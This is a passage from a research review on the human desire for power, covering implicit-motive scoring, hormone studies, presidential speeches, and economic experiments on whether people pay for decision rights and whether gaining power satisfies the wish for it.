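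Story scores and questionnaires correlate nearly as weakly for achievement and affiliation, which most people are happy to admit to, so people hiding a wish for power because it sounds bad can't be the main reason for the weak correlation. Noise in the story scores doesn't explain it either. If the two methods measured exactly the same thing, story scores with a reliability of only 0.30 should still correlate at about 0.5 with a good questionnaire.

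The two methods may also give different results because they cover different situations. To test this, Schultheiss and colleagues wrote a questionnaire about the same pictures, with items that matched Winter's scoring categories. The answers still did not reliably agree with the stories, though they did agree with an ordinary questionnaire.

McClelland concluded that people have two separate systems of motivation. Implicit motives are tied to emotion, and people are largely unaware of them, while explicit motives are the goals and values that people knowingly attribute to themselves. Story scores predict behaviour that questionnaires do not, which is the best argument against the simpler conclusion that the stories do not measure motives at all. In one study of persuasion, people with high power scores gestured more effectively and spoke more fluently, although their scores did not predict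 which arguments they used.

Questionnaires seem to predict deliberate choices better than story scores do, though much of the evidence comes from research on achievement. The psychologists Brunstein and Hoyer found that story scores predicted how well people performed on an attention task, while questionnaires predicted whether they chose to continue with it. Someone deciding whether to trade authority for money is making a deliberate choice, so a questionnaire may be more informative than their stories. Experiments that put a price on power observe the choice directly, so they don't have to rely on either measure.

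### Dominance, prestige and leadership

Questionnaires also make it easier to separate the wishes that a single story score combines. *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) divides the wish for power into three motives. People with a strong dominance motive want to coerce others into doing what they want. Those with a strong prestige motive want to be admired and respected, mainly for their skills and knowledge. Those with a strong leadership motive want to take responsibility in a group and direct it towards a common goal. In the terms used earlier, prestige is a form of status, while dominance and leadership are two ways of having power.

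Four hundred people answered the questions, and three separate scales fitted their answers much better than one or two. People who scored high on one motive tended to score fairly high on the others too, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. Men scored a little over half a standard deviation higher than women on dominance.

People with a strong dominance motive reported more anger and verbal aggression, and were more hostile and retaliatory in games where they divided money. People with a strong prestige motive feared losing their reputation. Those with a strong leadership motive were emotionally steadier and more helpful. Only the leadership motive predicted higher rank at work after controlling for the other two.

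Suessenbach and colleagues also showed that two established power questionnaires had mostly measured the wish to lead, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. Findings that people who want power are successful or responsible may therefore be weak evidence about people who want to coerce. The two groups might also respond differently to an offer to share power. Someone who wants to direct a group could be satisfied with a term as its elected chair, but someone who wants to coerce its members might not be, because an elected chair has to put up with members who refuse to obey.

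### Careers, management and self-restraint

Schultheiss and Köllner report that people with high story scores for power are more likely to reach the top levels of large hierarchical companies and tend to be more effective managers. They don't say how large these links are. In *Power is the great motivator*, a reprinted article for managers, McClelland (2003) argues that this is because people with a strong achievement motive like to do things themselves and get quick, concrete feedback, while a manager has to get results through other people, which suits someone who enjoys influencing them.

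McClelland's work on managers focused on what he called the leadership motive pattern, which combines a strong power motive with a weaker affiliation motive and high self-restraint. Tests of the pattern can have small samples. In *The power motive and managerial success*, Cornelius and Lane studied all 21 centre managers at a company that taught second languages, along with 18 curriculum directors. In a group of 21, a correlation has to be above about 0.43 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would usually miss a modest effect and would probably overstate any it found.

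Researchers measure self-restraint, or "activity inhibition", by counting how often a person uses negations such as "not". Power-motivated people who use many negations generally influence others more skilfully and with more attention to the situation, while those who use few express the motive in more self-centred ways. It is not obvious why the word "not" should indicate restraint, and the main reason to take the measure seriously is that it has helped to predict behaviour in many studies.

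Schultheiss associates the power motive with successful careers, but also with alcohol abuse, violence in relationships and political radicalism. Power-motivated people also show more concern for the next generation. In conversations between members of an oppressed minority and members of the majority, minority speakers with high power scores were warm and engaging rather than demanding, and their listeners remembered more of what they said. But power-motivated leaders are susceptible to flattery from subordinates and tend to give them little say in decisions.

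Responsibility is another influence, and the handbook that includes *Power motivation revisited* has a separate scoring system for it. Growing up with younger siblings appears to contribute to a more mature form of the power motive, perhaps because older children have to look after somebody. Winter has suggested that power-motivated politicians may be less aggressive if they accept that their own role in history is limited. McClelland and others tried to capture this contrast by distinguishing "personalised" power, which serves oneself, from "socialised" power, which serves others. Suessenbach and colleagues object that researchers have defined these terms inconsistently. For example, only some count unrequested help as a sign of personalised power.

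Self-restraint may also be stressful. In a study of male students, McClelland and colleagues found the highest adrenaline levels in those who had a strong power motive, often faced challenges to their power and held back their impulses.

### Presidents and war

Winter applied his scoring system to speeches so that he could study leaders he couldn't ask to write stories about pictures. In an early study with Richard Donley, he scored the inaugural addresses of 12 US presidents. Time magazine reported that Theodore Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy had the highest scores, with 8.3 power images per thousand words, followed by Harry Truman with 7.3 and Lyndon Johnson with 6.8. Winter later scored every president's first inaugural address. According to Schultheiss, presidents who used more power imagery were more likely to take the country to war and to be assassinated, and historians were more likely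 to call them great.

An obvious objection is that presidents seldom write their own speeches. Winter (2011) answers it in *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician?*, a profile of Barack Obama. Obama's speechwriter Jon Favreau wrote most of his inaugural address, but Winter argues that Obama presumably chose Favreau because he could put Obama's thoughts into words that felt right to Obama. The two talked for an hour before Favreau began, then passed the draft back and forth four or five times. This is a reasonable defence for a president who works closely with one writer, but it is less convincing for one who reads out what a committee has prepared.

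A more serious difficulty is that the state of the country also affects what a president says. Winter compares speeches given on the same occasion, but under different circumstances. When Lincoln gave his first inaugural address in 1861, seven states had already left the Union, and a president in that position will talk about force and authority whatever his personality. There have also been few presidents, and only four have been assassinated. The three outcomes may not be independent, because historians may admire some presidents for leading the country through a war.

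*War Motives*, a summary of Winter's data on international conflicts, compares nine crises that ended in war with nine that ended peacefully. Those that ended in war had more power imagery and less affiliation imagery, and both differences were too large to be likely by chance. Power imagery minus affiliation imagery, on a standardised scale, rose from −8.3 to 3.3 in messages between Britain and Germany in July 1914, but fell from 10.7 to −10.5 in messages between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

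These figures could help to warn of a war, but they don't show that a love of power causes wars. Governments that expect to fight will write more about threats and force, even if they would rather avoid fighting. The Cuban figures also show that a government's power imagery can fall sharply within days under the same leaders, which is too fast for the change to come from a lasting disposition. Winter's analysis of speeches by British sovereigns from 1603 to 1988 can't reveal any one person's motive either, because the speeches cover too many monarchs and ministers.

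### What winning and losing do to hormones

Laboratory contests give researchers more control, because they can decide who wins. Schultheiss and colleagues had same-sex pairs compete over several rounds at repeating a complicated pattern of movements. They arranged for one person to win most rounds, and measured hormones in saliva before and after. In three studies of young men in the United States and Germany, those with higher power scores had a larger rise in testosterone 15 to 20 minutes after winning, and a larger fall after losing.

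Unlike men, women with higher power scores had a rise in testosterone whether they won or lost, with a correlation of about 0.29. *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* reports that the hormone estradiol came closer to the male pattern, rising in power-motivated women after a win and falling after a loss.

The contests also affected learning in the same way for both sexes. Power-motivated winners became better at the movements they had practised, without realising they had learned anything, and power-motivated losers became worse. People with very low power scores learned better after a defeat than after a victory. Schultheiss and Köllner take this as a sign that some people dislike having an impact on others, which would mean the wish for power is far from universal.

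Some of the hormone results look too strong to trust. Among men who watched *The Godfather Part II*, changes in testosterone correlated with changes in power score at 0.86. The true correlation is probably much lower, because story scores taken a day apart correlate at only 0.71, and it would be surprising if they correlated more strongly with a hormone than with each other.

Other findings conflict. *Leader emergence and affective empathy* notes that only some studies support the theory that gaining status raises testosterone and losing it lowers it. *The Relationship Between Multidimensional Motivation and Endocrine-Related Responses*, a systematic review, describes two experiments on social stress and the stress hormone cortisol. Participants with a stronger power motive had a larger cortisol response in one experiment and a smaller response in the other.

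Schultheiss and Köllner suggest that the hormonal rise after a victory may keep a person motivated for another fight. If so, winning would increase the desire for power, at least briefly. But the contest experiments measured hormones and learning, and a winner who has learned a movement well does not necessarily want to compete again.

### What the scores can say about satiation

A story score ranks people by how strong their power motive appears to be. It does not measure how much power would satisfy each of them, or how much money they would accept instead. Of two people with the same score, one might be content to run a school while the other would be dissatisfied with anything less than running a country.

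To find out whether gaining power weakens the power motive, researchers need people's scores from before and after they gain it. Winter followed the 1996 US presidential candidates over time but did not compare them with similar people who had gained no power. According to the University of Michigan's *Political psychologist analyzes what makes Bill and Bob run* (2007), power had become a stronger motive for Bill Clinton and a weaker one for Bob Dole. Both men had held high office for years, so their cases conflict on whether power weakens the motive. Denzinger and Brandstätter also found the wider evidence on how motives change over a lifetime inconclusive.

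Even a clear fall in a president's score after taking office would be hard to interpret. If Atkinson was right that a motive recedes once a person has acted on it, the lower score might only reflect the orders the president had already given that day.

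## Will people pay for power that brings them nothing else?

People who hold power nearly always get something else with it. A head of department who fights to keep control of a budget may enjoy controlling it, but she is also protecting her salary, her reputation and the projects she likes. An observer can't tell from the fight which of these she cares about, and a story score combines a wish to impress people with a wish to command them. Economists have approached the problem by setting up a decision, removing the other benefits of making it, and testing whether people will still give up money to be the one who decides.

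### The price of keeping a decision

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) began with decisions that affect both the decision-maker and someone else. Their Swiss participants played a delegation game in pairs. One player, the principal, starts with the decision right and can keep it or hand it to the other, the agent. Whoever ends up with it chooses between two risky projects, one of which usually suits the principal better and the other the agent. That person also chooses and pays for an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds.

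The principal names the lowest effort she would accept from the agent. The agent commits to an effort level without seeing her minimum, and gets to make the decision if that effort meets it. Since her minimum cannot influence the agent's effort, she has no reason to exaggerate. If she sets it too high, she will sometimes keep a decision she would rather have handed over, and if she sets it too low, the opposite can happen. Her best answer is the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it away.

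In one of the ten games, success pays the principal 220 points under her preferred project and 190 under the agent's, and failure pays 100. If she cares only about her average earnings, she does best with an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points and leaves her with 136 on average. She would also average 136 by delegating to an agent who put in an effort of 40, because she would not pay for the effort. She should therefore delegate to any agent who offers 40 or more. If she insists on at least 60, at which delegating would earn her 154 on average, she is prepared to lose up to 18 points to keep the decision.

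A principal might have other reasons for her choice, such as a dislike of risk or concern for the agent's pay. To allow for these, Bartling and colleagues later offered each principal the same prospects as lotteries. The control lottery had the payoffs and odds of keeping the decision, and the delegation lottery had those of delegating to an agent who just met her minimum. For each lottery, she stated the smallest certain sum she would accept instead. She did not know that the lotteries came from her own earlier choices.

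In the game, the principal had treated keeping control and delegating as equally good when only the first gave her the decision right. The lotteries offered the same two prospects without that right, so any difference between the prices she put on them should be the value she had placed on having it. On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% above the control lotteries.

The gap also rose roughly in proportion to the stakes, which matters for whether wealth could satisfy the wish for control. If the pattern holds at any scale, someone who would give up a sixth of €10 to keep control would also give up a sixth of €10 billion. If keeping a decision instead gave people a small, fixed pleasure, they would give up the same few points for it however much money was involved, and in a rich enough world the sacrifice would be trivial.

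But the stakes in the laboratory covered a tiny range. Half the games were copies of the other half with every payoff and cost doubled. In a French repetition of the experiment, where 100 points were worth €2.50, doubling raised the difference between success and failure in the game above from €3 to €6. A pattern found at these stakes may not hold when the sums are large enough to change somebody's life. The experiment also varied the importance of the decision, whereas the abundance argument is about people becoming richer.

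Theory gives a reason to expect people to pay more for control as they get richer. If the utility of money is logarithmic and making a decision is worth a fixed amount of utility, rich and poor people will give up the same fraction of their wealth to make it. The rich will therefore pay more, because each extra dollar is worth less to them but the decision is worth just as much.

### Liking power or disliking interference

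A principal who keeps the right to decide determines the agent's pay and also stops the agent from determining hers. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which of these she valued. A decision right usually provides freedom, power and protection from interference together, so Neri and Rommeswinkel designed a card game to separate them.

Their participants, 244 students in Cologne, also played in pairs. Each card has one side for each player, who earns more if that side is green than if it is red. Whoever holds the decision right picks one of two cards, which determines what both players earn. The first player bids for the right, and the computer draws a number at random. If her bid is at least as high as the number, she pays the number and picks the card. Otherwise, the second player picks. Because she pays the number drawn rather than her own bid, she does best by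 bidding exactly what the right is worth to her.

Suppose green pays a player 75 points and red pays her 25. With the decision right, she takes the green card and gets 75. Without it, the other player takes the card he prefers, which is equally likely to pay her 75 or 25, so she gets 50 on average. The right is worth 25 points to her if she cares only about average earnings, and somewhat more if she dislikes risk. Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each person's attitude to risk with separate questions about lotteries. After allowing for it, they estimated that people still overbid by about 20% of the stake, the difference between the green and red payoffs. In an average round, that was about 11 points, or 90 euro cents.

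They then changed what the right included. In half the rounds of the main versions, the second player would earn 70 points whichever card the first player chose, so choosing gave her no power over him. She did not bid reliably more or less in these rounds than in matching rounds where she did have power. In another version, the first player could win access only to a single card, which was always green on her side. Winning gave her no choice of cards and no influence over the other player's pay. It only stopped him from choosing for her. People overbid by about as much as before.

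Interference aversion best explained the bids of between 56% and 77% of participants, but the 56% comes from versions in which winning gave the first player freedom and also protected her from interference, so a taste for either would have produced the same bids. Only the 77% is for interference alone, and it is based on 22 people. Neri and Rommeswinkel also had to measure interference aversion as the gap between people's bids and their answers about lotteries. They acknowledge that any other difference between the two tasks could have contributed to the gap. For example, some people may have bid more because they like winning auctions.

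The game was also a poor test of whether people like power. The first player could change the other player's pay, but she never saw the colours on his side, so she did not know whether she was helping or hurting him. Neri and Rommeswinkel accept that somebody who likes power might not find this satisfying.

Their results do not clearly support the idea that people value control more when the stakes are higher, either. They compared two models, one in which avoiding interference is worth a fixed sum and one in which it is worth a fixed share of the stake. In the main versions, each model fitted best for a little over a quarter of participants. In the single-card version, the fixed-sum model fitted best for 55% and the fixed-share model for 23%.

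### When a computer makes the other decision

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) took up the same question about motives in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeating the delegation game in France and Japan. They analysed the choices of 274 principals, each of whom played one of three versions. In the first, the agent was a person. In the second, a computer program replaced the agent, so the principal had nobody to have power over and nobody who could interfere with her. In the third, a program made the agent's decisions but a person received the agent's pay, so the principal had power over someone without being exposed to that person's decisions.

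Ferreira and colleagues estimated what each motive contributed by subtracting the value of control in one version of the experiment from its value in another. When only a program was involved, principals still valued control at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. Adding a person whose pay depended on the principal raised that value by about 6 points in France and lowered it by about 9 in Japan. Having a person decide instead of a program lowered the value by about 1 point in France and 12 in Japan. None of these four changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that principals were motivated by self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision.

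This is hard to reconcile with the card game. If people mainly dislike having other people decide for them, they should care less about control when the alternative is a program, yet Japanese principals cared about twice as much. But an experiment by Butler and Miller, which Neri and Rommeswinkel cite, does seem to show a dislike of interference by people. Participants wanted more compensation for a risk when another person deliberately chose the outcome than when a random device did.

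One reason for caution about self-reliance is that it is measured as what remains after the other motives are ruled out, so it includes any bias in the method. Suppose a principal demands from the agent the effort she would have made herself, because that seems fair, but otherwise maximises her average earnings. She will appear to value control in six of the ten games, whether the agent is a person or a program, and the value she appears to place on it will double when the payoffs double. Bartling and colleagues considered explanations based on limited rationality and rejected them. But Ferreira and colleagues themselves describe the game as abstract and demanding, and a rule of thumb like this would produce much of the pattern they found.

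### Paying to decide another person's pay

In the card game and the delegation game, the person who decides also has money at stake. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, removed this complication in their Power Game. Player A can accept $12.30 each for herself and an anonymous player B, or she can pay a price, which varies between rounds up to $2, to choose any amount for B between nothing and $16.30. B makes no decisions, so A cannot be protecting herself from him, and she knows exactly what she will earn from either option.

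A might pay because she cares how much B gets, so the game has a second part to test this. Suppose she paid $1 and gave B $5, which left her with $11.30. In the second part, she chooses between that same result and $12.30 each. If she wanted B to have only $5, she should be willing to give up the dollar again. If she now takes the equal payment, she must have paid for something other than the result. Pikulina and Tergiman infer that she paid for the act of choosing B's pay.

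About 28% of the 288 American students behaved this way and showed no sign of caring about the amounts themselves. Another 8% seemed to care about both power and B's pay, so about 36% seemed to have some liking for power. The 28% were willing to give up more than a tenth of their own possible earnings. About 47% of students never paid a positive price in either part, as we would expect of people who care only about their own money.

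Pikulina and Tergiman guarded against other explanations for why students paid. Students who did not pay still had to type a few characters on the next screen, so that nobody would pay just to have something to do. Students never learned whether they were really player A or player B, so they had little opportunity to impress anyone. Pikulina and Tergiman also had the students repeat the first part at the end, to check whether they had merely changed their minds.

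The students who paid only for power chose amounts for B across almost the whole range, so they were not consistently generous or cruel. Nearly all the students who cared about B's pay gave him the maximum every time. This may help explain why some earlier experiments made people look spiteful. Many people will pay to reduce a stranger's earnings when they can choose the exact reduction, but they are less malicious when they must pick between two fixed results. Some of them may have been paying to set the amount, which they could only reduce.

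Three variations helped to narrow down what people were buying:

- When A could give B no more than $12.30, about as many students paid for power, but they paid less for it.
- When a charity replaced B, hardly anyone paid for power. If people simply enjoyed having more options, they should have paid for this too.
- When paying meant that a computer would pick B's amount at random, the power buyers again almost disappeared.

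The last result also helps to explain why players showed so little liking for power in the card game. There, the first player affected the other's pay but could not decide it. In the delegation game, too, the principal could choose a project and its chance of success, but luck determined what the agent earned. People seem to want to choose what happens to another person, not merely to be a cause of it.

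### Deciding between strangers

Player A in the Power Game always had some say over B's earnings, because even declining to pay for more power meant choosing $12.30 for B. Gomez-Martinez and Herz point out that Pikulina and Tergiman therefore measured the wish for more power, not the wish for some power over none. Gomez-Martinez and Herz instead compared controlling a decision with leaving it entirely to someone else.

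The researchers recruited 1,800 people online in Britain, Germany, Mexico, Poland, Portugal and the United States. In the first step, each person made ten choices between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. One option always gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 and the second an amount that a computer adjusted after every choice. Someone might prefer the unequal payment when the second stranger got 1,600 points and the equal payment when that stranger got 1,400. Further choices would narrow the range to the amount, perhaps 1,500, at which the person had no preference between the two options.

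The second step used the same two options and a new pair of strangers. The participant could choose between the options herself or let another participant, the delegate, choose. The price of choosing herself varied across ten rounds, from paying 500 points to receiving 500. She decided in private, and only the price affected her own 2,000 points. If she was indifferent between the options, she could not get a better one by choosing herself or a worse one by letting the delegate choose.

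The method found a point of indifference for 1,514 people, who divided as follows. One pound was worth 1,200 points.

| Attitude to deciding | Share of people | Average amount given up |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to decide | 41.4% | 163.5 points (14p), or 8.2% of their 2,000 points |
| Indifferent | 39.8% | Nothing |
| Paid to avoid deciding | 18.8% | 93.9 points (8p), or 4.7% of their 2,000 points |

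Across the whole sample, the average was 49.9 points (about 4p) in favour of deciding. It was positive in all six countries and more than three times as high in Mexico as in the United States. Men and women did not differ.

These figures depend on people having been indifferent between the options. If the first step missed someone's point of indifference, they would slightly prefer one option and have an ordinary reason to pay for the choice. Gomez-Martinez and Herz therefore repeated the analysis with the 1,005 people whose first ten choices were perfectly consistent. Their average was only a little lower, at 43.9 points, so such mistakes explain little of the result.

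The people who paid most for power had somewhat different values from the others. They put less weight on equality when dividing money between the strangers. By the main estimate, someone who wanted only to maximise the strangers' total would pay about 33 points, or 3p, more for power than someone who refused to give either stranger less than the equal payment. Those who paid more were also more favourable to army rule and to strong leaders who need not bother with parliament or elections, and less favourable to democracy. They were more conservative on social and economic questions, and more inclined to accept hierarchy between groups.

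The political links were weak, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.1 or less after allowing for personality, income and other characteristics. How much a person would pay for power therefore predicts very little about their politics. The links also do not show that a liking for power makes people authoritarian, because the questionnaire measured both at the same time. People who already approve of hierarchy may instead find it more natural to decide for others.

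The questionnaire also asked whether people can get rich only at the expense of others or whether wealth can grow enough for everyone. This question bears directly on the abundance argument. If people wanted power because they thought the amount of wealth was fixed, they might lose interest in power once they saw that wealth could grow. But answers to this one question had no reliable connection with how much people paid for power.

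The amount people paid was also only weakly related to their answers about power. Those who paid scored higher on a standard questionnaire about power motives, but the link was no longer reliable once Gomez-Martinez and Herz controlled for personality and background. They suggest that the questionnaire does not separate liking power itself from liking the status and influence over events that power can bring.

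### Recognition and unused power

Most power in ordinary life is visible to other people, unlike an anonymous decision about two strangers' pay. *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) tested whether being known to have power is part of the attraction. Participants played a version of the Power Game in one of three conditions. Some did not know whether their own decision or their partner's would count. Others knew that their own decision counted, but their partner would learn only that some other player had influenced the result. The rest knew that their partner would see both their instructions and their choice.

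Neither knowing that they held the power nor being recognised as the power-holder changed how people behaved. If they had been buying power to gain status, those whose partners would find out should have bought more. But a few minutes of a stranger's attention is very little recognition, and fame may still attract people to politics. Recognition can also be unwelcome. In an earlier experiment by Dana and colleagues, which Gidseg describes, people dividing $10 with a stranger could instead leave with $9, while the stranger got nothing and never heard about it. They took the $9 much less often when the stranger would not have learned about the decision anyway.

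Gidseg also let people choose how much power to buy. Both players started with $12.30. The first player could spend up to $2, and each dollar she spent widened the range within which she could change her partner's earnings. Suppose each dollar lets her raise them by up to $3. If she spends a dollar but raises them by only $1, she has paid for options she did not use, since 35 cents would have been enough. People often bought more power than they used. They learned nothing new between buying the power and setting the amount, so they seem to have valued having the options.

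Participants fell into four groups according to what they did with their power:

- 37% raised their partner's earnings on some occasions and lowered them on others. This group bought the most unused power.
- 28% bought power repeatedly and never lowered their partner's earnings.
- 24% bought power no more than once.
- 10% bought power repeatedly and never raised their partner's earnings.

About three quarters therefore bought power more than once. This share is not comparable with the 36% and 41% in the two earlier experiments, because Gidseg's groups include people who bought power to give their partner more money, and because people could buy power in amounts as small as 5 cents.

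The most puzzling result comes from a version in which people could change only their partner's "points", which were worth nothing and appeared on the screen beside the partner's earnings. Many bought as much control over the points as over real money. Gidseg takes this as evidence that they valued discretion, meaning the range of options open to them. But it is doubtful that changing a worthless number on a stranger's screen gives someone power over that person in any sense that matters. These buyers may have enjoyed making choices, or felt they were supposed to do something with the game.

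Gomez-Martinez and Herz have the same problem, because they did not test whether people would pay to make a similar choice that affected nobody. The best evidence that the other person matters still comes from Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment, where hardly anyone paid for the same range of choices when the recipient was a charity. Gidseg's group who only ever lowered their partner's earnings also seemed to care about real effects, since those who had played for money first bought much less power over points.

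### How strong is the wish for power?

Pikulina and Tergiman found a liking for power in 36% of American students, and Gomez-Martinez and Herz found it in 41% of a broader sample in six countries. The similarity is reassuring because the two teams ruled out other motives in different ways. Ferreira and colleagues did not detect a liking for power in France and Japan, but their result is compatible with the other two. Some people like deciding for others and some dislike it, so the average effect is small. With only about 40 to 60 principals in each version in each country, the study could easily miss an average preference worth 2.5% of what people had to spend.

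Most people appear to care more about controlling their own outcomes than about controlling other people's. The best direct comparison is an experiment by Ertac and colleagues, summarised by Neri and Rommeswinkel, in which people were willing to pay to make decisions for others but would pay more to make their own. It is unclear whether they mostly dislike interference, as the card game suggests, or want to carry out their own plans, as Ferreira and colleagues believe. In either case, they could get what they want without having power over anyone else, but not from a settlement that made them rich and left somebody else in charge of their lives.

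It is less clear how many people avoid power. Almost a fifth of the people studied by Gomez-Martinez and Herz paid to avoid deciding, while Gidseg found that a dislike of power was very rare. The difference may come from what happened when people refused power. In Gidseg's game, refusing was free, so someone who mildly disliked power would look much like someone who was indifferent. Refusing also left both players with the same earnings. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment, refusing passed the decision to the delegate, which may have appealed to people who did not want to be responsible for giving one stranger less than another.

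The amounts people paid are hard to interpret. Gomez-Martinez and Herz believe they have found a lower limit on what people will pay for power, because choosing between two equally acceptable payments is about as little power as anyone could have. Someone who pays 14p for that might pay a great deal to run a ministry. But 14p is also little enough to spend out of curiosity, and people might be less willing to pay for power if it cost them a month's salary. The participants also named their prices before they had held any real power, and having it might change how much they valued it.

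These experiments show that some people want power for itself, but not that these are the people who seek high office. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's full sample, those who paid more for power were slightly less interested in politics than those who paid less. Among the most consistent participants, there was no reliable difference.

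## Does getting power satisfy the wish for it?

Getting power may satisfy the wish for it, as eating satisfies hunger, or it may make people want more. Psychologists have found evidence for both, partly because they have studied different things. Some gave people more control over their own lives, while others looked at people with influence, status or money. Wanting more power is also different from refusing to give up the power one has, and a person can do either without the other.

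### Power and choice as substitutes

The best-known case for satiation comes from six experiments that Ena Inesi and colleagues published in 2011. They reasoned that power is control over what other people do, that choice is control over one's own outcomes, and that both serve a more general need for control. If so, people who lack one should want more of the other, and people who have enough of one should care less about the other.

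In one experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants read about a boss or an employee and imagined how they would feel in that role. They then considered buying glasses or ice cream from a shop with three options or one with fifteen. Those who imagined being the employee were more willing to drive further or wait longer for the shop with fifteen. In other experiments by Inesi and colleagues, people deprived of choice expressed a greater desire for a high-power position.

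Further experiments compared people who had power, choice, both or neither. Those with neither were clearly dissatisfied, but people could be content with either one, and having both added little. We would expect this if people have a limited need for control. It also suggests that wealth could weaken the wish for power, since money buys choices, although the experiments gave people choices and imaginary jobs rather than money.

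Imagining a job for a few minutes is a mild way to make someone feel powerless. The result that matters most here is also ambiguous, because a boss directs other people and has more say over her own day. Someone who has just been denied a choice may want the boss's job for that freedom and have no interest in directing anybody.

### Is it autonomy that satisfies?

Joris Lammers and colleagues tried to separate two attractions of a powerful position, autonomy and influence over others, in nine studies published in 2016 with participants from Europe, the United States and India. People wanted power more when they associated it with autonomy, but not when they associated it with influence. Gaining autonomy reduced the desire for power, but gaining influence did not. According to Leach and colleagues' account of this research, people who could increase either their autonomy or their influence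 were more likely to choose autonomy.

Two earlier experiments had suggested the same thing. In *Striving for personal power as a basis for social power dynamics* (Van Dijke and Poppe, 2006), participants made decisions alongside another person, whom the researchers simulated. The researchers separately varied how much control each had over the other's decisions. When participants could change these amounts, most reduced the other person's control over them, but they did not increase their own control over the other person. The results were similar in the second experiment, even though the other person's decisions conflicted with the participant's, which gave participants a practical reason to want more control.

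People may want power mainly for autonomy, but Leach and colleagues found no clear sign that power brings it when they asked people to recall having control over others. Those who recalled controlling others felt much more autonomous than those who recalled being controlled (by 1.41 standard deviations), which helps explain why people might expect power to bring autonomy. But they felt no more autonomous than people who recalled their last trip to buy groceries, and less autonomous than people who recalled being free of others' control (by 0.70 standard deviations). Gaining influence may therefore help someone escape another person's control without otherwise making them freer.

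This would explain how a limited wish could look endless. Suppose a deputy manager is tired of having her decisions overruled and wins promotion to manager. She now has to answer for thirty people, and the directors examine her results every month. She still lacks the freedom she wanted, so she tries to become a director. Her colleagues think her ambition grows with each success, but she might have stopped seeking promotion much earlier if she had been left to make her own decisions. Leach and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the freedom of the powerful because tyrants and "fat cat" bankers come to mind more easily than conscientious managers do.

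### The theory that people want more as they rise

The Dutch psychologist Mauk Mulder believed that exercising power is satisfying in itself. In his theory, people try to narrow the gap between themselves and someone more powerful, and they try harder when the gap is small, so a deputy director should want the director's job more than a clerk does. He also thought that people with more power try to widen the gap between themselves and those below them. If Mulder was right, promotion would usually strengthen the wish for power, because it brings the next position closer.

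Some experiments fit the theory. *Minimal Social Categorization, Political Categorization, and Power Change* describes the basic finding that people at the bottom of a hierarchy are less inclined to take over the top position than people in the middle. This is evidence about power rather than status or wealth, but participants in such studies hold their ranks only during the experiment.

Later tests had mixed results. Bruins and Wilke (1992), in *Cognitions and behaviour in a hierarchy*, distinguished a version of the theory about differences between people from one about differences within a person. Their first experiment did not support the version about differences between people. Within individuals, it supported the claim that the powerful try to widen the gap below them, but not the claim that people strive harder as they approach the top. A second experiment, with measures closer to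 Mulder's, supported both claims when comparing people. According to an obituary of Mulder by the European Association of Social Psychology, Bruins's research further supported the theory. That summary is generous, because an effect that appears mainly with one kind of measure may be due more to the measure than to ambition.

Another possible explanation for the deputy's interest in the director's job is that she thinks it is her turn. *Upward power tendencies in a hierarchy* (Bruins and Wilke, 1993) contrasts Mulder's theory with what it calls the bureaucratic rule, that only someone from the level immediately below may take over a vacant position. A hierarchy with many levels could distinguish between the two explanations. If Mulder is right, willingness to take the top job should rise gradually from the bottom rank upwards, whereas the bureaucratic rule predicts a single jump at the rank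 just below the vacancy.

Mulder (2004), in *De logica van de macht* ("The Logic of Power"), relied largely on his own observations. He and two colleagues worked with a class of about thirty pupils aged around sixteen, in which a few boys dominated every discussion. Four girls said they were happy to let them. During one discussion, the researchers repeatedly sent the most talkative pupils to another room, until only the quietest were left, including the girls. The girls were soon arguing energetically, and said afterwards that they had enjoyed taking part themselves.

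Mulder saw this as an example of his rule that people would rather exercise power than be subject to it, even if they say otherwise. But the girls enjoyed a discussion among equals once the boys had gone, and did not command anyone. This fits at least as well with the view that people want autonomy. Mulder makes a similar leap when he concludes that Dutch workers wanted power because they were willing to stay on late in life only if nobody else was their boss. Lammers would presumably say that they wanted autonomy. At least part of their disagreement is about what to call power.

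### Wanting more status and more money

Research on status and wealth offers clearer evidence that having something strengthens the desire for it. *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps, 2020) concludes that having high status makes people want it more. But status is different from power, and a scientist who wants more admiration the more she receives may not want to run anything.

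One way this could happen is that success changes how people see themselves. Jordan and Mahadevan (2026), in *Ego, Elevation, and Exclusion*, surveyed 528 students at a Canadian university up to three times, two weeks apart. They compared each student's scores with that student's usual scores, so that lasting differences between students would not distort the results. Students who were more narcissistic than usual, meaning more arrogant and self-promoting, tended to want more status two weeks later and to feel that they had more. Students who wanted more status than usual, or felt that they had more, also tended to become more narcissistic.

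So a student who feels admired may become more self-important and then want still more admiration. But the results varied with the questionnaire used to measure narcissism, and a month is too short to show whether the process continues. It may well stop, as Jordan and Mahadevan describe an earlier study of 94 people in which narcissistic members of a discussion group had high status at first but lost it over four months.

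High status can be good for people even if it leaves them wanting more. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who felt they had high status had better psychological health, while those who aspired to higher status had worse psychological health. Each link remained after they controlled for the other, and neither depended on the other, so wanting more status went with worse health even among people who already felt they had high status. The direction of cause is uncertain, since anxiety may make people crave respect.

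Research on the desire for wealth offers the closest evidence on whether riches satisfy people. In studies described in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Niklas Steffens asked more than 1,000 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "I want to have lots of money". People with higher incomes, and people who placed themselves in a higher social class, wanted wealth more. The same pattern appeared in survey data from more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions.

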